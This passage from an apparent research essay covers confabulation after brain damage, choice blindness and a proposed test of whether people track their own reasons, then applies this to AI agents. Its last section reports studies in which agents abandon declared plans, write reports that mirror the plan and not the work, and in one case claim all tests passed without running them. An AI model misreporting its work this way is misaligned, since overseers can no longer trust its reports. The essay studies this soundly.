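They can also differ. In the version of the Leeds trip where the woman is mainly escaping a deadline but believes she is going for her brother's sake, she might tell her manager that the hospital has asked for a relative to be there. The deadline moved her, her brother is the reason she believes she has, and the hospital's request is her justification. Her running account would have to mention the deadline to be accurate about why she is going.

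### Confident answers after brain damage

Most clinical confabulations are as ordinary as M.B.'s errand. Another patient, M.G., told his radiologist that he had come to the hospital only to accompany a friend, and that the friend's neurologist had noticed M.G. had problems too and sent him for a scan. There was no friend, but the radiologist suspected nothing. A 67-year-old woman with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder, said her illness had begun with a sore throat that kept her off school until her mother called the doctor. Dalla Barba and La Corte think such patients usually mistake a habit or a repeated event for a single event. In the studies they cite, fewer than 5 per cent of confabulations were bizarre or fantastic.

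Evidence from brain damage suggests that people don't confabulate simply because they have forgotten what happened and need something to say. According to Dalla Barba and La Corte, Gilboa and Moscovitch's review of 79 cases of confabulation found no patients with hippocampal lesions. They add 28 cases that the review didn't cover, also with normal hippocampi, and say that people with complete damage to both hippocampi have amnesia but don't confabulate. If so, an ability to construct stories doesn't by itself lead people with amnesia to invent their pasts. D.A., for example, could tell a good story about a frog but didn't fill the gaps in his memory of his own life with false events.

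The "none of 79" finding is less clear-cut than it sounds, because Dalla Barba and La Corte also list Alzheimer's disease among the conditions in which people confabulate, and they note that even early Alzheimer's shrinks the hippocampus. They therefore claim that people who confabulate keep at least part of the hippocampus on at least one side. They also argue that the hippocampus generates the confabulations, which is much harder to establish because researchers have found lesions in more than twenty other brain regions in these patients. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues, 2018) discusses confabulation as one way that memory can go wrong after damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the area injured in M.L. and EVR. In one study it reviews, people with this damage could describe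 a single remembered moment in as much detail as healthy people, but in another, such patients had trouble recalling how a whole event unfolded.

### The shovel and the chicken

Clinical confabulation is mostly about past or imminent events. Experiments with split-brain patients, whom Dennett also discussed, bear more directly on people's accounts of their reasons. Surgeons have cut the bundle of fibres connecting these patients' two hemispheres to treat severe epilepsy, so a researcher can show a picture to only one hemisphere. In most people, the left hemisphere controls speech and the right hand, and the right hemisphere controls the left hand.

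*Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* describes the best-known of these experiments, from the work of the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga. The experimenter showed a chicken claw to a patient's left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right. The patient then pointed to matching cards, choosing a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When the experimenter asked him why, he answered using his left hemisphere, which had not seen the snow, so the accurate answer about the shovel would have been "I don't know". Instead, he said it was simple, and that he had picked the chicken to match the claw and the shovel because chicken sheds need cleaning out.

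The snow scene had led him to choose the shovel with his left hand. He probably didn't think he had any reason for the choice until the experimenter asked for one, and then he worked out a justification from the cards and the claw. An onlooker who had seen only the cards and the claw might have given the same answer.

This case is one answer from one man, and patients don't always have an explanation ready. The review *Split-Brain* describes a patient called Joe, who drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared where only his right hemisphere could see it. His comments showed no insight into why he had drawn it. Split-brain patients are also rare, and their surgeons had cut the main connection that would have carried the missing information. We can therefore infer little from the patients' mistakes about how often other people misjudge their reasons.

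Philosophers and neuroscientists also disagree about whether a split-brain patient has one mind or two. If he has two, the speaker who explained the shovel was inventing a story about someone else's reason, much as the woman at her window did about a stranger's suitcase. He would have been wrong about that reason without noticing that it wasn't his, and he answered as easily as if he had been explaining his own choice.

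### Stockings, novels and rented homes

People with intact brains make similar mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, pretended to be running a consumer survey and asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but when the interviewers asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position. When the interviewers suggested that position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it. In a similar study, 378 people compared four different nightgowns. They also favoured the one on the far right and never mentioned its position.

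In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", then answered questions, one of which asked them to name a detergent. Memorising related pairs doubled the share of students who gave the target answers, such as Tide for the detergent, from 10 to 20 per cent. The students could remember nearly all the pairs but hardly ever cited them as a reason. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

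People also reported influences that weren't there. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some students read a version without a passage about the baby's filthy crib. Leaving out the passage made no detectable difference to how moved the students were, yet 86 per cent of those who had read it said it had increased the emotional impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted almost exactly the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their responses by asking what would plausibly cause them, as an onlooker would. On this view, an explanation is correct when the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

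This conclusion goes well beyond the experiments. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had mostly chosen situations where they expected people to be wrong, although they added that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Critics also pointed out that most of the experiments show only that people were wrong as a group. Position must have influenced some of the people who chose the right-hand stockings, but others might have chosen that pair anyway, and we can't tell them apart.

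A more recent objection, made in *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), is that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision-making process with the process itself. A shopper might be right that she chose a pair of stockings because it seemed the best, without knowing why it seemed the best. The pair's position on the right helped cause her choice, but nobody would count that in its favour. A running account has to keep track of reasons, so it can leave out a cause like this without getting her reason wrong.

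The objection works less well for another of Nisbett and Wilson's studies. They showed students an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. In one version he was warm and enthusiastic, and in the other he was cold and distrustful. His accent was the same in both, but most students who saw the cold version found it irritating. These students said his accent, looks and mannerisms had made them like him less. They were aware of both their dislike of him and their irritation at these traits, but the dislike had caused the irritation.

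A large recent study suggests that people report their reasons more accurately when they choose between options with clear features. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make a hundred choices between homes to rent, or between films. Each option had nine features, such as a home's size or the traffic nearby. Afterwards the participants said how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers estimated the real weights from the choices. Reported and estimated weights had average correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for films, where 1 would be a perfect match. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted only 0.44 for the homes.

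Morris and colleagues also tested the idea that people know no more about their choices than an onlooker does. They showed each participant's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The observers' correlations were lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, which is good evidence that people had some knowledge of their choices that they hadn't inferred from watching themselves.

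But the researchers had told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and had given them a list of the features that might matter. Someone explaining why she bought a pair of stockings has neither advantage. She could know her general priorities and still be wrong about what settled one choice. Even with both advantages, participants' accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and those who rated themselves as insightful were no more accurate than the others.

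### The wrong photograph

In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Hall, Johansson and colleagues complained that nobody was continuing Nisbett and Wilson's research with new experiments. Their remedy was to study *choice blindness*, which they had first reported in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005). They showed people two photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face, and asked why the participant had chosen it. Most of the time people didn't notice the switch, and they explained a choice they hadn't made. Some praised a feature that the face they had chosen lacked.

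This avoids a weakness of the stockings study, because the experimenters know which individuals gave a wrong explanation. It also reveals a more basic mistake, because within seconds of choosing, these participants were wrong about what they had chosen as well as why. Shoppers who overlooked the effect of position still knew which stockings they had picked.

The effect has appeared in many settings. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013), forty people experienced 120 swaps of a face they had chosen for another. They noticed 11 per cent at once and 9 per cent when they saw the face they had really chosen, and after the experiment they claimed to have found something odd about another 13 per cent. In a supermarket, shoppers noticed only about a third of the swaps between jams or teas they had just tasted or smelled. During a Swedish election campaign,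 Hall, Strandberg and colleagues secretly changed people's answers to a political survey and asked them to explain the new ones (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013). People detected no more than 22 per cent of the changes.

Perhaps some participants notice the swap and are too polite to mention it. Johansson and colleagues reply that people explain swapped choices with as much emotion, detail and certainty as real ones. They also report that people's pupils widened when they detected a swap but not when they missed one. But in an Argentine experiment, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues found that people were less confident about altered answers than about unaltered ones, even when they hadn't detected the change (*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, 2017). People may register that something is wrong without being able to say so.

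A more charitable reading is that a participant who says "I like her earrings" is truthfully describing what he likes about the face in front of him. His mistake is to think that the earrings explain his earlier choice, which is reasonable because people don't expect researchers to swap the cards. Choice blindness experiments may therefore exaggerate how often people are wrong about their choices in ordinary life, where such swaps don't normally happen. But the experiments do show that explaining a choice feels much the same to people, and sounds much the same to others, whether or not they made that choice.

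### Do mistaken accounts do anything?

The researchers asked for reasons only after the split-brain patient had pointed and the shoppers had chosen. Because the researchers set that order, these studies don't show that people generally act first and explain later, or that their explanations have no effect on what they do. To find out whether an explanation has an effect, we have to see what the person does after giving it.

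Johansson and colleagues showed people the same pairs of faces again. When there had been no swap, people chose the same face the second time in 93.3 per cent of trials. After a swap, this fell to 56.6 per cent. After a swap they hadn't noticed, it was 43.8 per cent, so in most of these trials people chose the face they had originally rejected.

They had also spent longer looking at that face, and people sometimes come to like what they have looked at. In a second experiment, Johansson and colleagues had one group spend ten seconds holding a photograph they knew they had rejected. These people stuck to their original choice 78 per cent of the time, compared with about 62 per cent after a swap, so a longer look doesn't fully explain the change.

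People may not need to explain a choice for it to affect them. The neuroscientist Tali Sharot and her colleagues told participants that they were choosing between holiday destinations whose names flashed by too quickly to see. Only nonsense symbols had appeared, so nobody had a reason to prefer either destination. Participants still gave higher ratings to the destinations they thought they had chosen, and Sharot's team found some of these changes up to three years later. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* reports no such change when participants believed that a computer had made the choice. The effect seems to depend on the belief "I chose this", which is the part of a running account that records what someone did rather than why.

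Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, tried to find out whether giving reasons adds anything:

1. Students in Sweden (140 in one experiment and 232 in another) marked on a scale from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with twelve political statements, such as one proposing that the state take schools back from local councils.
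2. A tablet then displayed four of their answers, after secretly moving two of them to the opposite side of the scale.
3. Half the students only read out these answers and said what position they implied. The other half also explained why they held that position.
4. All the students could correct any answer, and they corrected about half of the altered ones.
5. They rated the same statements again a few minutes later, and once more after about a week.

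When students had accepted an altered answer, their opinion moved towards it by about 20 points if they had only read it out, and by about 30 if they had also argued for it. A week later the shifts were still about 10 and 20 points. In the two experiments, 41 and 47 per cent of the accepted altered answers were on the opposite side of the scale from the student's original opinion a week later, compared with 12 and 17 per cent of unaltered answers.

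The evidence that false answers changed opinions is strong, but the evidence that arguing for them made the change larger is weaker than it looks. The researchers randomly chose who would give reasons, but the students decided which answers to accept, so the accepted answers in the two groups may have differed from the start. If we count every altered answer, including those that students corrected, the group that gave reasons shifted only about 3 points further, and the difference wasn't statistically significant in either experiment. Among students who accepted a false answer, those who argued for longer didn't shift noticeably further either.

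Not every false account lasts. Strandberg and colleagues note that preferences changed in a 2014 study of faces, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, but the change was gone after a week. Rieznik and colleagues found no change in voting intentions in Argentina, although the Swedish election study had found one.

Researchers also disagree about why the changes occur. *Depolarizing American voters*, which found Democrats and Republicans equally susceptible to false feedback, suggests that people treat their survey answers as behaviour and infer the reasons behind them. Memory may also contribute, since in *Self-delivered misinformation* people who hadn't noticed a change to one of their answers later gave an answer closer to the false one 68 per cent of the time. *The right face at the wrong place* adds several possibilities, including people's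 need to be consistent with choices they think they have made. That explanation is close to Velleman's claim that people tend to do what fits their account of themselves, but the others don't require such a tendency.

Whatever the mechanism, a false account can affect what people do, as it did when M.B. went to the door because of his. Healthy people can also act on a false belief about their past. In *Lasting False Beliefs and Their Behavioral Consequences*, researchers falsely suggested to 180 people that egg salad had made them ill as children. A significant minority came to believe it, and the belief affected their behaviour.

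This disproves the claim that accounts never affect what people do, but it doesn't show that agents need them. If someone kept no account of her choices, the card trick would have had nothing to corrupt, and she might have picked the face she preferred both times.

### Did any of these people stop being agents?

All of these people could still make goal-directed movements. Even the split-brain patient used each hand to pick a card related to what one of his hemispheres had seen.

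Most of the people in these studies also acted for reasons. The shoppers picked the stockings that seemed best to them because the interviewer had asked for the best. On the standard theory that descends from Davidson, they could act for that reason without knowing everything that had made that pair seem best. On Anscombe's view, they had to know what they were doing, and they knew they were choosing stockings. The shovel is a harder case for her view. If the patient learned what his left hand had chosen only by looking, he knew about it as people know their stomachs are rumbling. Pointing at the shovel would then not be an intentional action of the man who spoke, though pointing at the chicken would be.

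The damage to plans is greater. After a week, a student who had opposed state control of schools might sign a petition in favour of it. She could plan to collect more signatures and do so competently, but her plan would rest on an answer that a tablet had given for her. M.B. was much worse off. He had a coherent plan and knew his reason for acting on it, but he couldn't carry it out because the taxi he meant to take wasn't there.

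So agents can act for reasons without a fully accurate account of them. These cases show that people who are good at constructing a plausible story can still be wrong about their own reasons, and that telling the story easily is no sign that it is true. They leave open whether an agent could do without any account at all, because everyone in them could give one, except perhaps Joe when he drew his hat.

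This matters most for morally responsible action, where other people ask for reasons to challenge them. Suppose a head teacher interviews the man with the European accent on a day when he is cold and distrustful. She dislikes him, turns him down, and sincerely tells her colleagues that pupils wouldn't understand his accent. She is still responsible for the decision, and she can defend it fluently. If her colleagues played her a recording of pupils following his lessons without difficulty, she would probably find some other fault with him. But if they told her that he had just come from a funeral, which would explain his coldness, she might see no reason to reconsider, because she believes she rejected him for his accent.

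## How could a test separate the two abilities in people?

The head teacher explains her decision fluently, but her colleagues can't tell from this whether the man's accent or his coldness turned her against him. They would need evidence of what influenced her that doesn't rely on her word. Researchers who want to test a running account have the same problem, and nobody appears to have published the kind of test that Craver called for in 2012. Even people's memory for their own actions gets little attention. Mazor, Seghezzi and Manohar (2026), in *Remembering what you did*, point out that none of the 617 studies in a meta-analysis of episodic memory measured how well people remembered what they had done or decided.

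Unlike a story task, a test of the running account has to ask the participant about what she herself is doing now, and the tester must know her real reason in advance. The tester must also interrupt her before she finishes, because she might infer the purpose from the finished product. The room and the questions should not contain clues to the answer.

The easiest way for researchers to know someone's reason for an action is to assign that reason themselves. Mazor and colleagues explain that someone who correctly reports turning right in a maze may remember the turn, or may only know that she would turn right there. Researchers usually avoid this problem by telling participants to perform arbitrary actions.

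### Folding cloths

Suppose a participant sits at a bare table and folds white cloths into quarters. They could be napkins for a lunch, bandages for a first-aid course, dusters for a museum or padding for a box of china. The folding looks much the same in each case. A trial might go like this:

1. The tester reads out all four reasons, then gives her a card with the one that applies, which he has drawn at random. She repeats it back to him and he takes the card away.
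2. She starts folding. A second tester, who doesn't know her reason, takes over.
3. After ten seconds, one minute, five minutes or fifteen minutes, he stops her and takes her to an empty room, where she can't see the cloths.
4. He asks who she is, what she was doing and why. She answers in her own words, then points to one of four cards showing the possible reasons.

She completes twenty of these trials over several days, doing five equally plain chores once at each delay.

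The tester reads out all four reasons so that she can't pick the right card just because it is the only one she has come across. This matters because some people with amnesia recognise things they can't recall. *Subjective experience of 'Stream of Consciousness Impairment' in three patients* (Servais, Gérard and colleagues, 2026) describes a man who forgot things within seconds or minutes but did fairly well on a test of recognising figures.

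In twenty further trials, nobody asks her anything. While she is folding, the second tester looks in and mentions that the lunch has been cancelled. She should stop, or at least ask whether to go on, if she is folding napkins, but carry on if she is folding bandages. These *news trials* show whether her reason still guides what she does when nobody has asked her to state it.

She also tells twenty stories about strangers doing chores. Each story has one character, one chore and one reason, and she tells it in about as many sentences as she uses to describe her own situation. Pictures supply the details, including the reason, as in the picture-book task. A coder who doesn't know her diagnosis passes a story if it connects the steps to one another and to the reason.

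### The observer's guess

A participant could name the right reason by guessing from general knowledge, without having kept track of it. Lynch and colleagues found that nine people with amnesia listed as many steps in routine activities, such as buying groceries or addressing a letter, as healthy people did.

People with memory problems seem to guess in this way. Lecouvey, Morand and colleagues (2019), in *An Impairment of Prospective Memory in Mild Alzheimer's Disease*, gave people errands to do in a virtual town. One was to buy a television guide at the newsstand. When patients remembered to stop somewhere and named an errand, it tended to be a typical but wrong one, such as buying a newspaper. If the errand had been to buy a newspaper, the same guess would have been mistaken for memory.

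To find out how much a participant could have guessed, the researchers show an observer a silent video of her folding, up to the moment when the tester stopped her. The observer picks from the same four cards and earns money for each right answer, like the observers in Morris and colleagues' study. The *self-knowledge margin* is then:

self-knowledge margin = participant's accuracy − observer's accuracy

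Suppose the participant names the right reason in 16 of 20 trials and the observer in 9. The participant's accuracy is 0.80, the observer's is 0.45, and the margin is 0.35. Someone picking cards at random would be right in about 5 trials, so the observer must have been lucky or seen something useful in the video. The participant may, for example, have smoothed the napkins more carefully than the dusters. If we had compared the participant only with chance, we would have credited her with a margin of 0.55, although she could have worked out some of those answers by noticing how she was folding.

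The margin can't be larger than one minus the observer's accuracy, so if a chore's purpose is obvious to the observer, the margin will be small however well she knows that purpose. The margin is also of no use when the question is what she is doing, because both she and the observer will correctly say that she is folding cloths, even if Anscombe is right that only she knows this without observation. For that question, testing whether she can still answer in the empty room is more informative.

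Random assignment also deals with an explanation that Morris and colleagues couldn't fully rule out. Their participants might have done better than observers because they knew things about themselves, such as that they would hate living in a small home. Morris and colleagues doubted this, partly because observers did no better when they were demographically similar to the person they judged. In the folding test, this kind of knowledge shouldn't help, because knowing that she loves giving lunches doesn't tell a woman which card the tester drew.

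### What the results would mean

The question trials and the stories can show whether a person can have one ability without the other. We also have to look at the news trials to learn whether an agent needs either ability. The table shows what each pattern of results would mean for someone who acts on a reason over several minutes.

| Running account | Stories | An agent needs a running account | Story construction is enough | An agent needs neither |
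|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Not tested | In trouble if she fails the news trials | Not tested |
| Poor | Good | In trouble if she passes the news trials | In trouble if she fails them | Half supported if she passes: she didn't need the account |
| Good | Poor | Not tested | Not tested | Half supported if she passes: she didn't need the stories |
| Poor | Poor | In trouble if she passes | Not tested | Supported if she passes |

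If a participant fails in the news trials, that doesn't refute the view that agents need neither ability. She might have failed because she had lost the intention itself or didn't understand the news.

Suppose she tells good stories and can't say why she is folding, but stops when she hears that the lunch is off. Defenders of the running account could reply that she must have an implicit account, or the news would have meant nothing to her. This reply is reasonable, but it would require them to give up the claim that agents need an account they can report. What remains is close to saying that someone who responds to her reasons must retain them in some form, and both Bratman and Burge could agree with that.

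The best evidence that the abilities are distinct would be a double dissociation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one man passes 18 of his 20 stories but names only 8 of his 20 reasons. He may have lost a specific ability, or it may just be harder to name a reason after an interruption than to tell a story from pictures, in which case almost any brain injury might affect the harder task first. Suppose also that a woman names 17 of her reasons but passes only 7 stories. The difference in difficulty can't explain both results, because she does better on the supposedly harder task.

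The woman's case would also be a problem for anyone who extended Hardt's view of mental time travel by treating the running account as a kind of narrative understanding too. On that view, nobody could lose narrative understanding altogether and keep a running account. People with the kinds of dementia that make it hard to tell the picture-book story coherently would be good candidates for testing this.

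### Changing the account halfway

Even if people with good running accounts always did well in the news trials, something else might be guiding them. A better test is to change the account and see whether their actions change with it.

In this version, the lunch needs cloths folded into triangles and the first-aid course needs squares. The participant's card says "lunch". After she has folded ten triangles, the tester stops her, offers to remind her what she is doing, and hands her a card that says "first-aid course" instead. The switch is borrowed from choice blindness experiments. He then lets her carry on.

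If she objects, the trick didn't change her account. If she accepts the card and tells the tester that she is making bandages, but goes on folding triangles, her new account isn't guiding her hands, though the intention she formed at the start may still be. If she switches to squares, the new account may be guiding her, but a simpler explanation is that she took the card as a new instruction, which she would follow whatever she thought she had been doing before.

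To separate these explanations, the tester openly announces a change of plan in some trials. After an open change, the ten triangles were right when she made them. But if the false card has changed her account of what she was doing all along, she should see the triangles as mistakes. She might apologise for them or wonder aloud how she got it wrong. The test isn't perfect, because a tidy person might refold the triangles in either case, but a mere instruction wouldn't be expected to make her see them as mistakes.

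The tester could also give a person with amnesia her true card back and see whether she does better in the news trials. This would be kinder and might help in everyday care, but it would be less informative because the card could restore her intention as well as her account.

There is already some evidence that people can accurately remember what they are supposed to do and still fail to do it at the right time. *Prospective Memory Impairment and Executive Dysfunction in Prefrontal Lobe Damaged Patients* describes two people, G.P. and V.B., who had to carry out certain actions after a set time. Healthy people remembered that they had something to do about 3.6 times on average. V.B. remembered once, and G.P. never started anything unprompted. After the examiner prompted them, G.P. carried out 15 actions correctly and V.B. recalled 13.5, close to the healthy averages of 15.3 and 14.4.

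### What else could explain the results

G.P.'s case also shows how much a prompt can matter. When a tester asks "Why are you doing this?", he implies that the participant has a reason, and she may start looking for one. Answering may also remind her of her task for the next few minutes. The news trials therefore involve no questions, and the tester who stops her shouldn't know her reason. He also has to accept "I don't know", which was K.C.'s honest answer when asked about tomorrow, without encouraging her to try again.

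At ten seconds, a participant may still have the word "lunch" in working memory, and she could keep it there longer by repeating it to herself. *Guideline "Transient Global Amnesia (TGA)" of the German Society of Neurology* (Sander, Bartsch and colleagues, 2023) gives a rough idea of the timescale. People having an attack of transient global amnesia, a sudden loss of memory that passes within a day, retain new information for only 30 to 180 seconds. The folding test includes delays shorter and longer than this range, and the second tester can chat to the participant while she folds to stop her from repeating the word.

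An account that lasts only as long as working memory is still a running account, as K.C.'s was when he played cards. But if the person being tested loses hers after three minutes, the tester needs to know whether she has trouble with her own reasons in particular or forgets everything people tell her. The tester could also tell her why a stranger in a video is folding cloths, then ask her for his reason after the same delay. If she forgets his reason as often as her own, a general memory problem would explain both.

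Comparing her with a healthy observer may also be unfair, because the observer may be better at guessing. Suppose she remembers five of her reasons and guesses badly on the rest, while the observer remembers nothing and guesses well. They might get the same score, so the comparison would miss what she remembers. She should therefore also act as an observer and guess the reasons of strangers in videos, which would show how well she guesses without inside knowledge. Even then, it is difficult to rule out inference altogether, as *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* notes in discussing reports of people's mental processes.

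The chores also shouldn't come from a participant's old routine. Mazor and colleagues discuss B.E., a shopkeeper who used to earn extra money doing stocktakes for other shops. After an operation on a blood vessel in his brain, he repeatedly claimed to have just done a stocktake or to have one coming up, often at shops where he had never worked. If a tester had asked B.E. to count tins and then asked him why he was doing it, he might have confidently given a reason that came from habit.

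A participant who struggles to speak can point to a card, and in the news trials she needs to understand only one sentence. If she can't understand it, the tester could show her a picture of the empty lunch table instead. The researchers should calculate the margin from the cards, so that fluent speakers don't gain an advantage, and use the participant's own words mainly to see what kinds of mistakes she makes.

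An assigned reason may also never become the participant's own. She might fold the cloths only because the tester asked her to, and treat the lunch as a detail to memorise. Mazor and colleagues raise a related worry that memory for instructed actions differs greatly from ordinary memory, in which people's own decisions shape what they have to remember. In a second version, she could choose one of the four reasons herself and seal it in an envelope before she starts. The reason would be more clearly hers, but her score would be harder to interpret because she could answer partly from knowing what she is like. If people did much better with reasons they had chosen, the assigned version would have underestimated them.

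The hardest problem is getting enough people and trials. If we treat the trials as independent, the invented margin of 0.35 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.63. Halving this interval would take about eighty trials. With only five trials at each delay, we couldn't say when her account failed. Researchers can't easily make up for this by testing more people, because severe amnesia with little other damage is rare. *Narrative construction is intact in episodic amnesia* had only four patients, and dealt with this partly by using a modified t-test designed to compare one person with a small healthy group.

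### The closest existing methods

Heavey and Hurlburt's beeper study of inner speech used *experience sampling*. In *Mind-Wandering in People with Hippocampal Damage*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2018) adapted the method for six men with hippocampal damage and twelve healthy men. Twenty times over two days, an experimenter waited for a quiet moment and asked each man what he had just been thinking about. The patients' minds wandered about as often as the healthy men's, but about a third of the patients' wandering thoughts concerned the present, compared with a fifth of the healthy men's. The patients also thought mostly in words, while the healthy men thought mostly in scenes.

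To catch the men's minds wandering, the experimenter had to question them at restful moments. The questions were therefore about idle thoughts rather than actions, and the experimenter had no independent way to check the answers. One precaution came closer to testing a running account. To make sure that the patients could remember their thoughts for long enough to report them, the researchers asked them to describe two unrelated experiments soon after taking part. All six described them accurately, which suggests that they could keep track of what they had been doing, but we can't tell from this whether they knew why.

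Tests of *prospective memory*, which is memory for intentions, come closer to separating the two abilities because the researchers know what each person is supposed to do. Researchers often score whether the person remembers that there is something to do separately from whether she remembers what it is. Zhou, Broster and colleagues (2012) did this with 19 people with mild cognitive impairment and 22 healthy people in *Deficits in retrospective and prospective components underlying prospective memory tasks*.

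Lecouvey and colleagues also scored the two separately, in 17 people with mild Alzheimer's disease and 15 healthy older people. Participants used pedals to drive through the virtual town to pick up a friend at the station, with seven things to do on the way. Some were odd, such as buying a pair of glasses at a fountain. Participants earned one point for stopping at the right moment and another for saying what they had to do there. The patients did worse on both, but were better at remembering that they had something to do than at remembering what it was. None of the patients remembered to take their imaginary medicine every two minutes.

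The experimenter reminded everyone about the friend at the start of the drive and scored only the errands, so a patient who forgot the friend but bought the stamps would have lost no points. In a running-account test, the experimenter would also have stopped the car between errands and asked the driver why she was going to the station.

The three patients described by Servais and colleagues would be good first subjects. They had severe amnesia from inflammation of both hippocampi and repeatedly felt that they had just woken up or become conscious again. One said it was "as if I was here without being here". They could still talk about what they were experiencing, so their trouble wasn't mainly with language. But the evidence comes from clinical interviews, and nobody stopped these patients in the middle of a chore to ask what it was for. Researchers would also need to consider whether repeated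 questions would distress them, especially the third patient, who was very anxious.

People with transient global amnesia might allow a clearer comparison, because each could take the test during an attack and again after recovering. According to Sander and colleagues, people always know who they are during an attack and can cook or drive, but they often don't understand the situation they are in. In *Episodic Autobiographical Memory Impairment and Differences in Pronoun Use*, such patients had no difficulty giving their names and occupations or talking about their children. A patient in *Two attacks of transient global amnesia within a year* remembered feeling lucid, but also wandering around the house and entering the study or the kitchen without knowing what they had wanted there. These differences are a good reason to score the "who", the "what" and the "why" separately. An attack usually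 lasts six to eight hours, so a tester would have to reach the patient quickly and have time for only a few of the twenty trials.

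## How would the tests carry over to artificial agents?

A language model is a program that has learned to predict what comes next from an enormous amount of text. It can easily make up a first-person account of why a woman might be folding white cloths. In *Social sentience in neural language models* (2024), Acciai, Perconti and Plebe had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write autobiographical stories by narrators of different ages, from small children to fifty-two-year-olds. They scored each story from 0 to 3 for setting, order of events and theme. The models' stories were about as coherent as those of people in earlier studies, or more so.

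Acciai and colleagues suggest that something like the integrity of a human self may be forming in these models. But the same model produced the memories of both the child and the fifty-two-year-old, and it had lived through none of the events. The memories are good evidence that the model can construct stories, but no evidence that it keeps a running account of itself. A person who explains herself fluently may be wrong about her reason, but she usually knows roughly what she is doing. A language model's explanation of what it has just done may be just another plausible story told in the first person.

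### Where a machine could keep an account

Suppose the woman with the bag asks a software agent to arrange her trip to Leeds. Most of these agents consist of a language model and a program that runs it in a loop. The model reads a working text, which begins with her request, and writes a command, such as a timetable search. The program carries out the command and adds the result to the text. The model then reads the longer text and writes the next command. *Slipstream* (2026) describes this text as the agent's working state, because it records what the agent has observed, what limits it must respect, how far it has got and what it still has to do.

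The most obvious place for an agent to keep a running account is its working text, but it could use other places too. *StateAct* (2026) describes an agent whose checklist the program stores separately and shows to the model again at every turn. An agent can also save notes or leave half-finished work in files. The model also has internal states, which are the numbers it computes as it reads. In an ordinary language model, the text determines these states, so two copies that have read the same text are in the same state. Such a model can carry a reason from one step to the next only if it can recover the reason from the text.

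A sentence about the agent in one of these places belongs to a running account only if it affects what the agent does. The line "I am booking the 7.10 because of the operation on Thursday" would count if it led the agent to cancel the ticket when the hospital postponed the operation, but not if it sat in a file that the model never read again. Agents often ignore their own records. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) altered what agents had stored from earlier attempts, and found that the agents relied on full records but often overlooked or misread condensed ones. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) had models declare a plan before starting. On three sets of tasks, only 22 to 45 per cent of runs kept to the plan's structure.

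An agent writes its final report too late for it to guide the work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' plans and final reports with logs of their actions in 5,851 sessions of writing software for real developers. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven. Some brevity is reasonable, since a typical report made four claims about a session of 59 actions. But the agents also dropped about 28 per cent of the steps they had announced, and the further they strayed from a plan, the more their reports resembled the plan instead of the work. In one report, an agent said that all the tests had passed, although it had only searched the test files without running them.

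Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich don't claim to know why this happens, and their comparison is rough because it sorts everything into six types of action. A storyteller who started from the plan and made the ending fit would produce the same drift. One remedy is to check what the agent did without relying on its story. The agent in *StateAct* can't finish until a separate check examines the stored data. In one case, this check found only 8 of the 14 events the agent was supposed to have added to a calendar.

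### Does the system report its real reasons?

Researchers can assign a reason to a person, but with a language model they can go further and train the reason in. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) further trained GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini, to weigh the features of their options in a set way. For example, a model might learn to give a lot of weight to a home's ceiling height and very little to its price. When the researchers asked for the weights, the models' answers correlated with the real weights at 0.54 and 0.50. The people choosing homes in the study by Morris and colleagues, who had some advance warning, did better.

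The extra training had set the weights, so the models couldn't have worked them out by guessing what most people want. But a model might have imagined a few choices between homes and inferred the weights from the ones it would pick. The models also reported their general priorities, not the reason for a particular choice. Training them on accurate reports made their later reports more accurate, which suggests that a poor score may partly reflect a lack of practice.

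For artificial agents, a second model can serve as the observer who watches a silent video of the woman folding cloths. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models on data about their own behaviour and on data about each other's. A model that could draw on something inside itself should predict its own behaviour better than another model trained on the same data, but neither did. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models to predict how they would behave in nine evaluations, then compared the predictions with what they did. Asking about "capable AI agents in general" worked just as well as asking about the model itself, and other models' answers about themselves were at least as good a guide, even for the most advanced models. The only reliable effect of asking in the first person was to make the predictions more flattering.

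A model's correct prediction about itself is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because the model could make the same prediction from a good theory of how AI models behave. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers some evidence that models do have self-knowledge. It replaced each model's explanation of its answer with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The original explanations were better guides to the model's behaviour, even when the substitutes came from stronger models.

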